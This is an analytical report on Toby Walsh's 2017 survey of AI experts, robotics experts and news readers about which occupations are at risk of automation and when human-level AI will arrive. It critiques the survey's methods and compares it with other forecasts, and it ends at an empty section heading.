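# Toby Walsh's 2017 survey of experts and the public on human-level AI and jobs

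## How the survey was built: the questions and the people who answered

In early 2017 Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, surveyed 301 researchers in AI and robotics and 548 readers of a news site. He asked them which of seventy occupations were at risk of automation, and when a computer would be able to do most human jobs. The researchers picked fewer occupations than the readers did. They expected the chance of such a computer to reach 50% in the 2060s, while the readers expected it to reach 50% in 2039.

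In 2013, two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, made the widely repeated estimate that 47% of employment in the United States was at high risk of automation. They labelled seventy occupations by hand and used a computer program to classify the rest. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked many more people to label the same seventy occupations.

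### The Oxford study

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne examined how much existing work machines could take over, considering only technical feasibility. They used data from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks and skills of each occupation.

1. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read the O\*NET descriptions of seventy occupations and gave each a 1 (automatable) or a 0 (not). A job got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, allowing for some simplification of the work. They chose the jobs they felt most confident about. The result was 37 ones and 33 zeros.
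2. They picked nine O\*NET ratings to capture what machines find hard. Three concern perception and handling (finger dexterity, manual dexterity, cramped work spaces), two concern creativity (originality, fine arts), and four concern social skill (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, caring for others).
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from the nine ratings. It computes a score *f* for each occupation and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*f*)), so a score of zero means 50% and a large positive score means nearly 100%.
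4. They ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data, and called everything above 0.7 high risk. Those occupations held 47% of US employment in 2010. Another 19% fell in the middle band and 33% below 0.3.

The 0.7 cut-off is a choice, and the share of jobs classed as high risk depends heavily on it. The Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland (2019) recalculated that share in *Behind the headline number* and got 64% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 31% with a cut-off of 0.9.

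The labels are the bigger worry, because Frey and Osborne's test of the classifier couldn't show whether the labels were right. They trained it on a random half of the seventy jobs and checked it against the other half, a hundred times. It scored 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This only shows that the labels follow a pattern in the nine ratings. If the people at the workshop were wrong in a consistent way, the classifier would learn the mistake and still score well. Coelli and Borland think some of the labels were wrong. Their main example is accountants and auditors, which got a 1 even though the O\*NET task list includes interviewing staff and interpreting an organisation's results. They also note that Frey and Osborne never explain how they combined the experts' opinions into a single label.

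Walsh's check on the classifier has the same limit. He reports that it did well on the seventy, since 94% of the jobs it classified as at risk had the label 1, and it identified 81% of all the jobs with that label. Applying the 0.7 cut-off to the scores in the Oxford appendix gives the same figures. Thirty-two of the seventy score above it, and all of those have a 1 except hunters and trappers, at 0.77, and waiters, at 0.94. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, count waiters as a case where the program did better than the humans, because a restaurant chain with no waiters opened in 2016, but one chain is weak evidence about an entire occupation.

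So asking more people for the labels was sensible. Walsh's survey collected votes on each of seventy occupations, but he did not retrain the classifier on the new answers, so the survey provides no alternative to the 47% estimate.

### The eight questions

The questionnaire had eight questions. Each of the first seven listed ten of the seventy occupations, with links to descriptions of the work, and asked for a yes-or-no label for each. Walsh grouped the occupations by the Oxford classifier's ratings. The first question held the five occupations rated most at risk and the five rated least at risk, the second held the next five from each end, and so on towards the middle. Within each question, the ten occupations appeared in random order.

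Applying that rule to the Oxford appendix gives the following lists. A dagger marks a job whose hand label does not match its column, such as one in the "most at risk" column that the Oxford group labelled 0.

| Question | Rated most at risk | Rated least at risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurance underwriters, data entry keyers, loan officers, credit analysts, claims adjusters | Physicians and surgeons, dentists, social and community service managers, preschool teachers, clergy |
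| 2 | Credit authorizers, file clerks, cashiers, farm labor contractors, gaming dealers | Registered nurses, marriage and family therapists, chief executives, preschool administrators, civil engineers |
| 3 | Switchboard operators, electrical equipment assemblers, paralegals, couriers, waiters† | Fashion designers, substance abuse counselors, lawyers, event planners, landscape architects |
| 4 | Accountants and auditors, industrial truck operators, tax examiners, human resources assistants, taxi drivers | Other healthcare practitioners, compliance officers, childcare workers, chefs, electrical engineers |
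| 5 | Sewing machine operators, technical writers, medical transcriptionists, parking lot attendants, machine tool operators | Physicists, hairdressers, concierges, athletes, zoologists |
| 6 | Meter readers, sheet metal workers, electrical drafters, fast food cooks, hunters and trappers† | Plumbers, flight attendants, surveyors†, judges, judicial law clerks† |
| 7 | Dishwashers, civil engineering technicians, maids†, delivery drivers, bus drivers | Economists, cost estimators†, transportation managers, market research analysts†, motorboat operators† |

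Walsh wanted the early questions to be easy so that people would not give up and would have some practice before the hard ones. Seven of the eight daggers are in the last two questions, which suggests he achieved this order. But it also meant that everyone reached the most debatable jobs when they were most tired. Every question mixed five high-scoring jobs with five low-scoring ones, which may have encouraged people to split their answers evenly. Someone who noticed this and answered five and five throughout would have classed 35 jobs as at risk.

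The survey used the same seventy jobs as the Oxford group but asked a different question. The Oxford group had asked whether a job's tasks could be specified well enough "to be performed by state of the art computer-controlled equipment", assuming that plenty of data was available. That question was about the technology of 2013 and included no date. Frey and Osborne added a time span later, when they described the jobs in their high-risk group as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Five years on, Osborne and Frey insisted that their study had given no timeline and "wasn't even a prediction".

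Walsh describes the Oxford labels as judgements about the next two decades, and he asked his own respondents about that period. But the Oxford wording asked what machines could do in 2013, and this difference can change an answer in either direction. A job that no machine could do in 2013 but that a machine probably could do in 2035 gets a 0 under the Oxford wording and a yes under Walsh's. The answers might be reversed for a job that machines could already do but that employers will keep giving to people because people cost less or the law requires it. So when Walsh's respondents disagree with the Oxford labels about a job, they may be answering a different question.

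It is also somewhat unclear what a "yes" meant, because Walsh does not print the exact wording of the job question. In most places he describes a "yes" as meaning that an occupation is "at risk of automation", but when he discusses single occupations in the journal version of the paper, he describes them as "likely to be automated". A cautious person could call a job at risk while thinking it will probably survive.

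The eighth question asked about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Walsh took the term and its definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It means the point when a computer "might be able to carry out most human professions", and do so "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave dates for a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that HLMI would have arrived, choosing each from eight answers: 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100, or never. They had already made seventy judgements about machines replacing people within twenty years.

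### The researchers

The survey ran from 20 January to 5 February 2017. Walsh recruited AI experts from among authors at two selective conferences, the 2015 meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), and 200 of them completed the survey. The 101 robotics experts were either Fellows in the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, or authors at its 2016 robotics conference, ICRA.

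These are real experts, and there are more of them than in most earlier surveys. However, Walsh doesn't say how many people he invited. People with strong views about AI may be keener to answer a survey about it, and without a response rate we can't tell how much this could have skewed the sample. By comparison, the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) went to 1,634 machine-learning authors and got 352 replies, or 21%. Walsh knew this problem well. He criticises Müller and Bostrom's survey partly because 64% of the delegates at a conference on general-purpose AI answered it, against 31% overall, and those delegates tended to give earlier dates.

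In the preprint he posted in June 2017, Walsh writes that he sent questionnaires to the robotics group "till we had at least 100 replies", which explains why the group has 101 respondents. *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, the journal version published online in June 2018, omits that sentence. Stopping at a target number is not a serious fault in itself, since the target didn't depend on what people answered. But it favours whoever replies fastest, and it makes the unreported number of invitations harder to guess. The other changes in the journal version are mostly additions, chiefly a section on individual occupations, and the samples and main results are identical.

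### The readers

Walsh recruited the third group through an article he wrote for The Conversation, a site where academics write for a general audience. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reprinted it on its blog. The article was about Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University that was about to beat four leading professionals. Walsh begins by listing games that people have lost to machines, from backgammon to Go. He then describes AI reading mammograms and beating human pilots in dogfights, and asks whether computers will eventually take all the jobs. He gives the Oxford estimate as 47% of US jobs at risk within two decades and mentions that the study rested on only seventy hand-labelled jobs. He then invites readers to help make a better prediction by taking the survey, with a donation to charity as thanks.

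Right after the invitation, Walsh adds that some jobs are clearly "under threat" whatever the survey finds, and names taxi drivers, truck drivers, radiographers and poker professionals. Taxi drivers appeared in the fourth question of the survey and delivery drivers in the seventh. Someone who clicked the link immediately might have missed that sentence, but is unlikely to have missed the 47% figure.

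This makes the comparison between experts and non-experts difficult to interpret. The two groups differ in how much they know about AI, what they had just been reading, and how they came to take the survey. Walsh sought out the researchers because of their publications, while the readers chose to open an article about a machine beating people and then volunteered for a survey about machines replacing workers. Any of these differences could produce a gap in the answers. The article most likely made readers expect more automation, and sooner, though parts of it could have had the opposite effect. Walsh tells them that the Oxford study had limitations, that poker is still unsolved for larger tables, and that technology will also create jobs. Many of the researchers must also have come across the 47% figure on their own.

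Walsh could have tested the effect of the poker article fairly easily by sending half of the readers to the survey from an article about something else, or by showing the poker article to half of the researchers. Without such a test, the survey shows that these groups gave different answers, but not how much of the difference is due to expertise.

It is also unclear who the 548 respondents were. Walsh gives some demographic figures, but they almost certainly describe The Conversation's readership as a whole: 36% in Australia and 29% in the United States, 85% with a degree, more than a third aged 34 or under, and 40% with an income of $100,000 or more. He introduces them as describing "the readers of The Conversation", and none of his eight questions asked about age, income or country. doc.surf's *the conversation website*, a copy of Wikipedia's article on the site, also gives exactly the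 same split by country for the site's whole readership in 2018. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, a summary by a group that collects forecasts about AI, instead treats the figures as data gathered from the respondents.

The profile describes the pool of readers that the volunteers came from. Walsh uses it only to infer that most of the volunteers were probably educated and few were AI researchers, which is reasonable, but he had no question to screen out the exceptions. We can't tell from it whether the people who finished a poker article and then sorted seventy occupations were younger, more technical or more worried about their jobs than the site's other readers. The count is also a little uncertain, because the table of job answers covers only 473 non-experts and Walsh doesn't account for the other 75. He introduces the group as "non-experts interested in the future of AI", which seems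 right, but calls them "the public" in the graphs and discussion.

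## Which jobs the respondents thought were at risk

The non-experts marked more of the seventy occupations as at risk of automation within twenty years than the experts did. They marked 36.5 on average, compared with 31.1 for the AI experts and 29.0, or about four in ten, for the robotics experts.

| Group | People counted | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
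|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 | 27.0 to 31.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 | 29.6 to 32.6 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 | 35.6 to 37.5 |

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the group's average. The confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved that average, given the number of respondents.

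Walsh's table starts the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' mean at 29.9 jobs, but his text gives 29.6. This report uses 29.6, which is correct, and the table's error affects nothing else. With a standard deviation of 10.8 and a sample of 200, the standard error is 10.8/√200, or 0.76. The interval therefore extends about 1.96 × 0.76, or 1.5 jobs, either side of the mean of 31.1.

Walsh compared the groups with t-tests, which estimate how often a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance if two groups really had the same average. The probability is less than 1 in 10,000 for the non-experts compared with either group of experts. For the two expert groups compared with each other, it is 0.096, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05. This doesn't show that the two expert groups agree, because the published averages and spreads suggest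 the true gap could be as small as zero or as large as four to five jobs.

Despite the tiny p-values, the answers of experts and non-experts overlapped considerably. On average, non-experts marked 5.4 more jobs as at risk than the AI experts did, a gap of half a standard deviation, and 7.5 more than the robotics experts, a gap of 0.7 standard deviations. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-expert would mark more jobs than a randomly chosen AI expert about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Two randomly chosen AI experts would typically differ by about 12 jobs, more than twice the average gap between AI experts and non-experts.

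This table omits 75 of the 548 non-experts Walsh counts elsewhere, but including them would not reverse the result. Even if all 75 had marked no jobs as at risk, the non-experts' average would be 31.5, still slightly above the AI experts' 31.1. The way Walsh recruited the readers is a bigger problem, and a t-test can't correct for it.

### The occupations with the largest gaps

Walsh gives exact votes for only four occupations, the ones on which experts and non-experts differed most. The last two columns show how the Oxford group labelled each job by hand (1 for automatable) and the probability of automation that the Oxford classifier then gave it.

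| Occupation | Experts who marked it | Non-experts who marked it | Oxford label | Oxford probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | 0 | 43% |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | 0 | 10% |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | 1 | 89% |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | 0 | 2% |

Most experts and most non-experts thought three of the four jobs were not at risk, though the size of the minority who disagreed differed between the two groups. Technical writer was the only job on which the majorities differed, as most non-experts agreed with the Oxford label and most experts did not.

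Walsh also mentions gaps of around 20 percentage points for several professional jobs: law clerks, market research analysts and marketing specialists, lawyers, and physicians and surgeons. The Oxford classifier gave physicians a probability of only 0.4%. The readers had just finished an article that mentioned AI reading mammograms, which may have influenced their answers about doctors.

These eight occupations explain only part of the overall difference. The two expert groups together rated an average of 30.4 jobs as at risk, about six fewer than the non-experts. The gaps on the eight add up to a little under two jobs. The remaining 62 occupations account for the other four or so, with an average gap of about seven percentage points each. The non-experts were therefore somewhat more likely to rate jobs as at risk across the list, and much more likely to do so for certain professions.

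Walsh sides with the experts on all four jobs. He doubts that economists should worry much, even if machines take over parts of their work, and he questions the classifier's 43%. He goes through the O\*NET task list for electrical engineers and says that machines won't soon design instruments or coordinate manufacturing, though he makes an exception for technical drawing. He expects the same for civil engineers. He concedes that programs could already write short news reports, but argues that they were far from being able to write the long, detailed documents that technical writers produce.

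He also cites US government projections of growth over the following decade: 5–9% for economists and electrical engineers, and 10–14% for technical writers and civil engineers. These are weak support because they cover ten years rather than the twenty in his question. They also forecast the number of people employed in each job, which depends on demand as well as on technology. Frey and Osborne had already pointed out that the government's forecasters assume normal technological progress and leave out breakthroughs. The projections therefore give no reassurance to someone who expects a breakthrough in AI.

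### Equal totals and agreement on each job

The non-experts' median was 37 jobs, the same number that the Oxford group had labelled as automatable out of the seventy. In the 2018 article, Walsh only notes that the two numbers are identical. In *More than programming?*, a book chapter on AI and skills, Walsh (2023) went further and wrote that the non-experts "agreed almost exactly" with the Oxford classifications.

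The totals can't show whether respondents and the Oxford study chose the same jobs. A respondent who marked as at risk all 33 jobs that Oxford labelled 0 (not at risk), plus any four of the others, would also reach 37 but would agree with Oxford on only four of the 70 jobs. Someone who picked 37 jobs at random would agree on about 35.

Respondents no doubt did much better than random guessing, since many of the jobs were easy to classify. But the votes Walsh published show that many non-experts disagreed with Oxford's labels. Nearly four in ten marked economists, whom Oxford had labelled 0, as at risk, and almost half did not mark technical writers, whom Oxford had labelled 1. The majority answer among non-experts still matches Oxford's label for all four occupations in the table above. It may also match for most of the other 66, but checking this would require the votes on every job.

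The experts, likewise, may have reached their lower total by crossing six or seven jobs off the Oxford list, or by crossing off more and adding some of their own.

### Whether more cautious labels would lower the 47%

In the 2023 chapter Walsh also argues that the size of the Oxford estimate comes from its training labels. Over half of the training jobs were labelled as at risk, so it isn't surprising that the classifier predicted the same for about half of all jobs. His experts labelled around 20% fewer jobs as at risk, and he writes that this would significantly reduce the prediction, but he gives no new figure. As a rough shortcut, taking a fifth off 47% gives about 38%.

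He is probably right about the direction. Changing some ones to zeros, and nothing else, should lower the risk the classifier predicts. But the average isn't enough to work out the size of the change, so finding it means running the classifier again.

Turning the votes into labels requires a rule. If 44% of the AI experts had marked each occupation, they would still have marked about 31 jobs on average, but a majority rule would label none of the seventy occupations 1. With the real votes, a majority rule would change the label on technical writers but not the labels on the other three occupations in the table.

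The effect on the 47% estimate also depends on which labels change. The classifier scores each unlabelled occupation by its resemblance to the labelled ones, so a lower-risk label for cashiers would also lower the scores of jobs with similar ratings for dexterity, originality and social skill. Because the 47% is a share of employment, a new score for a job that employs millions of people can affect it more than a new score for one that employs a few thousand. If an occupation resembles none of the seventy labelled ones, the classifier assigns it a probability of one half, however cautious the labels are.

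Frey and Osborne claim that slight changes to the training set are unlikely to alter their results much, citing their test on random halves of the seventy jobs. The test is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on which jobs they included, but it can't show whether the labels were too generous, which is Walsh's point.

An Austrian study, *The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021), comes closer to the missing experiment. Stephany and Lorenz collected new labels from 35 people, 21 of them experts in machine learning and 14 from companies in fields such as construction, insurance and retail. They asked whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over the characteristic tasks of each of Austria's 100 most common occupations "to a significant degree" within ten years. At least three quarters of the experts agreed on 45 occupations, answering yes for 16 and no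 for 29. Stephany and Lorenz then linked these labels to an OECD survey of what individual workers do in their jobs, and used several models to predict the risk for everyone else.

| Model | What the model learned from | Share of Austrian workers at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | Yes-or-no labels on the 45 agreed occupations | 45% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | The same yes-or-no labels | 46% |
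| Fractional response | The share of experts who said yes to each occupation | 12% |

Only 36% of the labels were yes, compared with 53% in the Oxford set, but the two yes-or-no models gave almost the same estimate as Oxford. This fits poorly with the idea that a smaller share of yes labels leads to a proportionally smaller estimate. The estimates were close partly because the models were trained on individual workers, who were split almost equally between yes and no even though the occupations were not. The comparison is rough because the country, the question and the task data all differed.

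The drop from 45% to 12% is more striking, because the same 35 people supplied the opinions. Stephany and Lorenz conclude that the choice of model explains most of the disagreement between earlier studies, which had put anywhere from 9% to 54% of Austrian jobs at high risk. But the model isn't the only reason for the drop. The yes-or-no models were trained only on occupations where the experts largely agreed, while the fractional model was also trained on those where they were divided. This pulls its predictions towards the middle, so few workers end up in the high-risk group. The share of experts who say yes also isn't the same as the probability that a job will be automated. If all of them thought a job had a 40% chance of automation, they might all say no.

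Anyone who retrained the Oxford classifier on Walsh's votes would have to decide whether to enter each job's vote share as a fraction or round it to 0 or 1. Of the experts, 12% thought economists were at risk, so the label for economists could be 0.12 or 0. That decision might well change the estimate more than the choice between the experts' votes and the non-experts' votes.

The Austrian experts also voted on two of the occupations in Walsh's table. About 35% said economists were at risk and 26% said civil engineers were, close to the figures for Walsh's non-experts (39% and 30%) and far from those for his experts (12% and 6%). The Austrian survey used a looser standard, since a job could count as at risk even if people kept doing much of it. This suggests that the wording of a question can shift answers by as much as the gap Walsh found between experts and non-experts.

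### The forecasts after ten years

The two decades in Walsh's question end in early 2037, so nearly half the forecast period has passed. Checking the forecasts means distinguishing whether AI can do a task, whether machines have taken over a whole job, and whether fewer people are employed in it. Any of these can happen without the others. Walsh says that airline pilots stay in the cockpit because passengers want them there, although the computer flies the plane most of the time. Employment can also fall for several reasons at once. He says the oil industry cut nearly half a million jobs when the oil price collapsed after 2014, and fewer than half came back once prices recovered, because companies had automated in the meantime.

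**Technical writing** was the job on which the expert and public majorities disagreed. Language models now write long technical documents, so the main technical reason Walsh gave for siding with the experts no longer holds. But the job also includes studying product samples, talking to designers and finding out what users need, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Writers* (August 2026), a US government profile of the occupation. The Bureau puts employment at 46,400 in 2025 and projects growth of 1%, or 400 jobs, by 2035. It expects new products to create demand for writers, and AI tools to limit that growth by making each writer more productive.

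Employment of technical writers may have fallen. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Outlook Handbook* gave a figure of 58,400 for 2019, which would mean a drop of a fifth in six years. But the figures in between vary widely. An earlier edition of the Bureau's *Technical Writers* gave 50,100 for 2023, and O\*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, which uses the Bureau's data, gives 56,400 for 2024. It's hard to believe that the occupation gained 6,300 people in one year and lost 10,000 in the next, so some of this must be noise or a change in method. The Bureau's growth projections have fallen more steadily, from 10–14% per decade when Walsh wrote his article to 7% from 2019, 4% from 2023, and 1% from both 2024 and 2025. These figures don't show that technical writing has been automated, but the non-experts' answer looks much more reasonable now than Walsh allowed in 2018.

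**Economists** held 18,600 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Economists*. The Bureau projects 5% growth by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. A quarter of economists work for the federal government, and the Bureau warns that employment will depend partly on public budgets, so budget cuts could be the reason if the number of economists falls by 2037.

**Electrical engineers** held 199,700 jobs in 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electrical and Electronics Engineers* projects 10% growth over the decade, driven by demand for products such as solar arrays and semiconductors. *Electrical and Electronics Engineers*, a profile on the careers site CareerPlanner, lists 324,600 electrical and electronics engineers together in 2016, with 7% growth expected by 2026. By 2025 the combined figure had instead fallen 8% to 297,900. These figures don't link the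 fall to automation, but they show that projections of growth, which Walsh used as evidence, can be wrong even about the direction of change.

The number of **civil engineers** has grown. EPA's fact sheet *Civil Engineer* (2021) put it at 327,000, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Civil Engineers* put it at 368,900 in 2024 and projects 5% growth by 2034. The Bureau attributes the growth to investment in roads, bridges and water systems. US states generally require engineers who serve the public directly to be licensed, and a licensed engineer can approve designs and sign off on projects. Software could therefore do much of the calculation and drafting without removing the need for a licensed engineer.

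The employment figures so far fit the experts' low votes for economists and engineers, but they support those votes only mildly, because rising demand can keep employment up even when much of the work is automated. In 2018 Walsh thought engineers were safe because machines would take over only a few aspects of the job. In the 2023 chapter he calls a similar argument about partial automation "problematic", since people who spend less time on each project can get the same work done with fewer colleagues. His example is that if software could do a quarter of lawyers' work, three quarters of today's lawyers could handle the current load. Whether jobs then disappear depends on whether making the work cheaper creates more of it. Walsh thinks it does in chemistry, where there is always more to discover, but not in processing insurance claims, because customers file a limited number.

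**Taxi drivers** were also on the list of seventy. The Oxford group labelled them automatable, and the classifier gave them an 89% probability of automation, the same as technical writers. Walsh doesn't report how his respondents voted on them, but 76% of the Austrian experts said yes to drivers of cars, taxis and vans. Opinion had changed quickly. Frey and Osborne recall that in 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to program, and that Google announced its self-driving cars six years later.

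Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, so a machine does the central task of the job there. Elsewhere, people still drive the taxis. Automation has not gone as far for economists or engineers as it has for taxi drivers in those cities. A fall in the number of taxi drivers wouldn't by itself show that machines had replaced them, because ride-hailing apps such as Uber also move work from taxi firms to other human drivers.

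## When the respondents expected human-level AI

The eighth question asked when HLMI, a computer able to do most human professions, would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. Walsh reports these medians:

| Chance that HLMI has arrived | AI experts | Robotics experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

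The experts' dates for HLMI were later than the non-experts' by seven to nine years at the 10% level, 22 to 26 years at 50%, and about half a century at 90%. Counted from the survey in early 2017, the non-experts' dates were 9, 22 and 43 years away. The AI experts' were 18, 44 and 92 years away, about twice as far at every level. The robotics experts' dates, at 16, 48 and 101 years, fit this pattern more loosely.

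### How Walsh calculated the dates

None of the nine years in the table was on the questionnaire. Respondents chose from six years between 2025 and 2100, or answered "after 2100" or "never". Walsh then estimated each median by interpolating between the two nearest years. He doesn't print a formula, but the usual straight-line version is:

median = *a* + (*b* − *a*) × (0.5 − F(*a*)) / (F(*b*) − F(*a*))

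Here F(*y*) is the share of the group that answered year *y* or earlier, and *a* and *b* are the neighbouring years on the questionnaire between which F passes one half.

In an invented example, 40% of a group answer 2050 or earlier and 63% answer 2075 or earlier. The median is then 2050 + 25 × 0.10/0.23, or about 2061, although nobody could choose that year.

The formula assumes that the people who ticked 2075 had in mind dates spread evenly between 2050 and 2075. That makes sense if everyone ticked the first option by which they thought the chance would reach 50%. But someone thinking of 2060 might have ticked 2050 because it was closer. If everyone rounded to the nearest option, "2050 or earlier" would mean "up to the middle of 2062", and the median in the example would be about 2073.

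In the answers people ticked, the two expert groups had the same medians: 2040, 2075 and "after 2100". The differences between them in the table, such as 2061 against 2065, come entirely from the interpolation and could easily be due to chance. With 101 robotics experts, a share near one half has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way, which would move the median in the invented example by about a decade. Walsh gives no margins of error for the dates, but he reasonably concludes that the two groups differed little.

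The evidence for a gap between experts and non-experts is much stronger. The median non-expert answers were 2030 for a 10% chance of human-level AI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These were one answer option earlier than the median expert answer at 10%, and two options earlier at 50% and 90%.

The non-experts' 10% date of 2026 also implies that at least 37.5% of them, but fewer than half, chose 2025, the earliest answer available. Fewer than half must have chosen it because the median falls after 2025. Since 2026 is a fifth of the way from 2025 to 2030, the share who chose 2025 plus a fifth of the share who chose 2030 must equal 50%. If the 2025 share were below 37.5%, the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

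The true share is probably near the top of that range, because the minimum of 37.5% would require every non-expert who didn't tick 2025 to have ticked 2030. If a quarter of all non-experts ticked 2030, for example, then 45% ticked 2025. These figures treat the median of 2026 as exact. If Walsh rounded it down from almost 2026.5, the minimum drops to about 29%. Some of those who ticked 2025 might have preferred an earlier year, but this wouldn't have changed the median, because their answers were already below it.

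The problem is worse at the other end of the scale. The 90% dates for the AI experts (2109) and the robotics experts (2118) both fall between 2100 and "after 2100". To interpolate, Walsh must have assigned a year to "after 2100", but he doesn't say which. If he used 2125, continuing the 25-year steps, then using 2200 instead would change the dates to 2136 for the AI experts and 2172 for the robotics experts. According to a review on Mal Warwick on Books, Walsh later gave a combined expert date of 2112, which has the same weakness.

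Fewer than half of each expert group gave a 90% date of 2100 or earlier, and fewer than half said "never". So the experts' 90% date was at least four decades later than the non-experts', but the exact years mean very little.

### Why an earlier survey gave earlier dates

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups about HLMI in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One group had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines that can do many kinds of work instead of one specialised task.

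| Group | Replies | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of the AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
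| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI unlikely would refuse to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI, did refuse, and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom therefore pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, and got three more answers. Nothing in these answers suggested that the people who didn't reply would have chosen later dates, but three answers are far too few to tell.

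Walsh's experts gave 50% dates of 2061 and 2065 for HLMI, later than the earlier survey's 2040, which was almost the same as his non-experts' 2039. Walsh had thought that advances in deep learning since 2013 might have brought expert predictions forward. He had also suspected that AGI researchers, the largest group in the earlier survey, would expect HLMI sooner than other experts.

There is good evidence that AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* compares public predictions made since 2000 and finds a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) found a similar difference in a survey at three conferences in 2018. One was a meeting on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. Its attendees expected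 systems that could do 90% or 99% of human tasks in roughly half as many years as people at the other two did, after adjustment for job, region and gender.

The difference doesn't show which group was right. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that people who already think general AI is close are more likely to work on it, but also acknowledges that AGI researchers might know something others don't. In the same collection of predictions, people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists had a median of 2101, half a century later than AI researchers outside AGI. This is weak evidence because there were only six of them, but Walsh found the opposite among readers of The Conversation, who expected human-level AI sooner than the experts did.

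However, AGI researchers explain only part of the gap between the two surveys. The other three groups had 50% dates of 2048, 2050 and 2050, so without the AGI group the overall median would have been between 2048 and 2050 instead of 2040. That is still 11 to 17 years earlier than the dates from Walsh's experts. (This calculation is slightly approximate because Müller and Bostrom counted a few people in more than one group.) AGI researchers don't explain the gap in the 10% dates, since all four groups gave dates between 2020 and 2024, about a decade earlier than Walsh's experts did.

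AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists the most-cited authors' 50% date as 2040, but Müller and Bostrom's paper gives 2050. The 2040 date would weaken Walsh's explanation further, but it is probably a copying error, because all three dates listed for that group are the same as those for all respondents combined.

The passage of time may explain some of the remaining difference. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when people are asked. If people estimate how long HLMI will take rather than name a calendar year, asking them four years later should make the predicted date about four years later.

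The answer format could matter more. Müller and Bostrom let people choose any year from 2012 to 5000, while Walsh offered no options between 2050 and 2075. If his respondents chose the first listed year by which they expected the chance to reach 50%, the experts' true median could be anywhere from just after 2050 to 2075. At the early end of that range, Walsh's experts would agree almost exactly with the most-cited authors. If the respondents instead chose the nearest listed year, the experts' true median would be at least 2062, and the two groups would really disagree.

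The two surveys also treated "never" answers differently, which affects the 90% dates most. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their medians. Only seven people (4.1%) said that the chance of HLMI would never reach 50%, so including them would hardly change the 50% date. But 28 people (16.5%) said it would never reach 90%. The median of 2075 therefore describes the other 142, about 71 of whom (42% of all 170 respondents) gave that year or an earlier one. Walsh's curves continue past 2100 to "never", so people who gave that answer count towards his totals and push his medians later. Comparing 2075 directly with 2109 or 2118 therefore exaggerates the disagreement.

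Other surveys confirm that the way people are asked to give their forecasts can have a large effect. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years from then. Others were asked for the chance by particular years, and their median didn't reach 50% until 40 years out. Walsh asked for years, as did Müller and Bostrom, so this effect can't explain why their results differ. But it suggests that the experts had no very firm date in mind, and Adamczewski advises against summarising such forecasts by the 50% year alone.

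Walsh also discusses a 2016 survey in which the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Etzioni defined superintelligence as far exceeding the best human brains in practically every field, which is a higher standard than HLMI. Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Because "more than 25 years" covers both 2050 and 2061, the answers can't show which of the two HLMI surveys better reflects what AI experts thought.

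### What "most human professions" means

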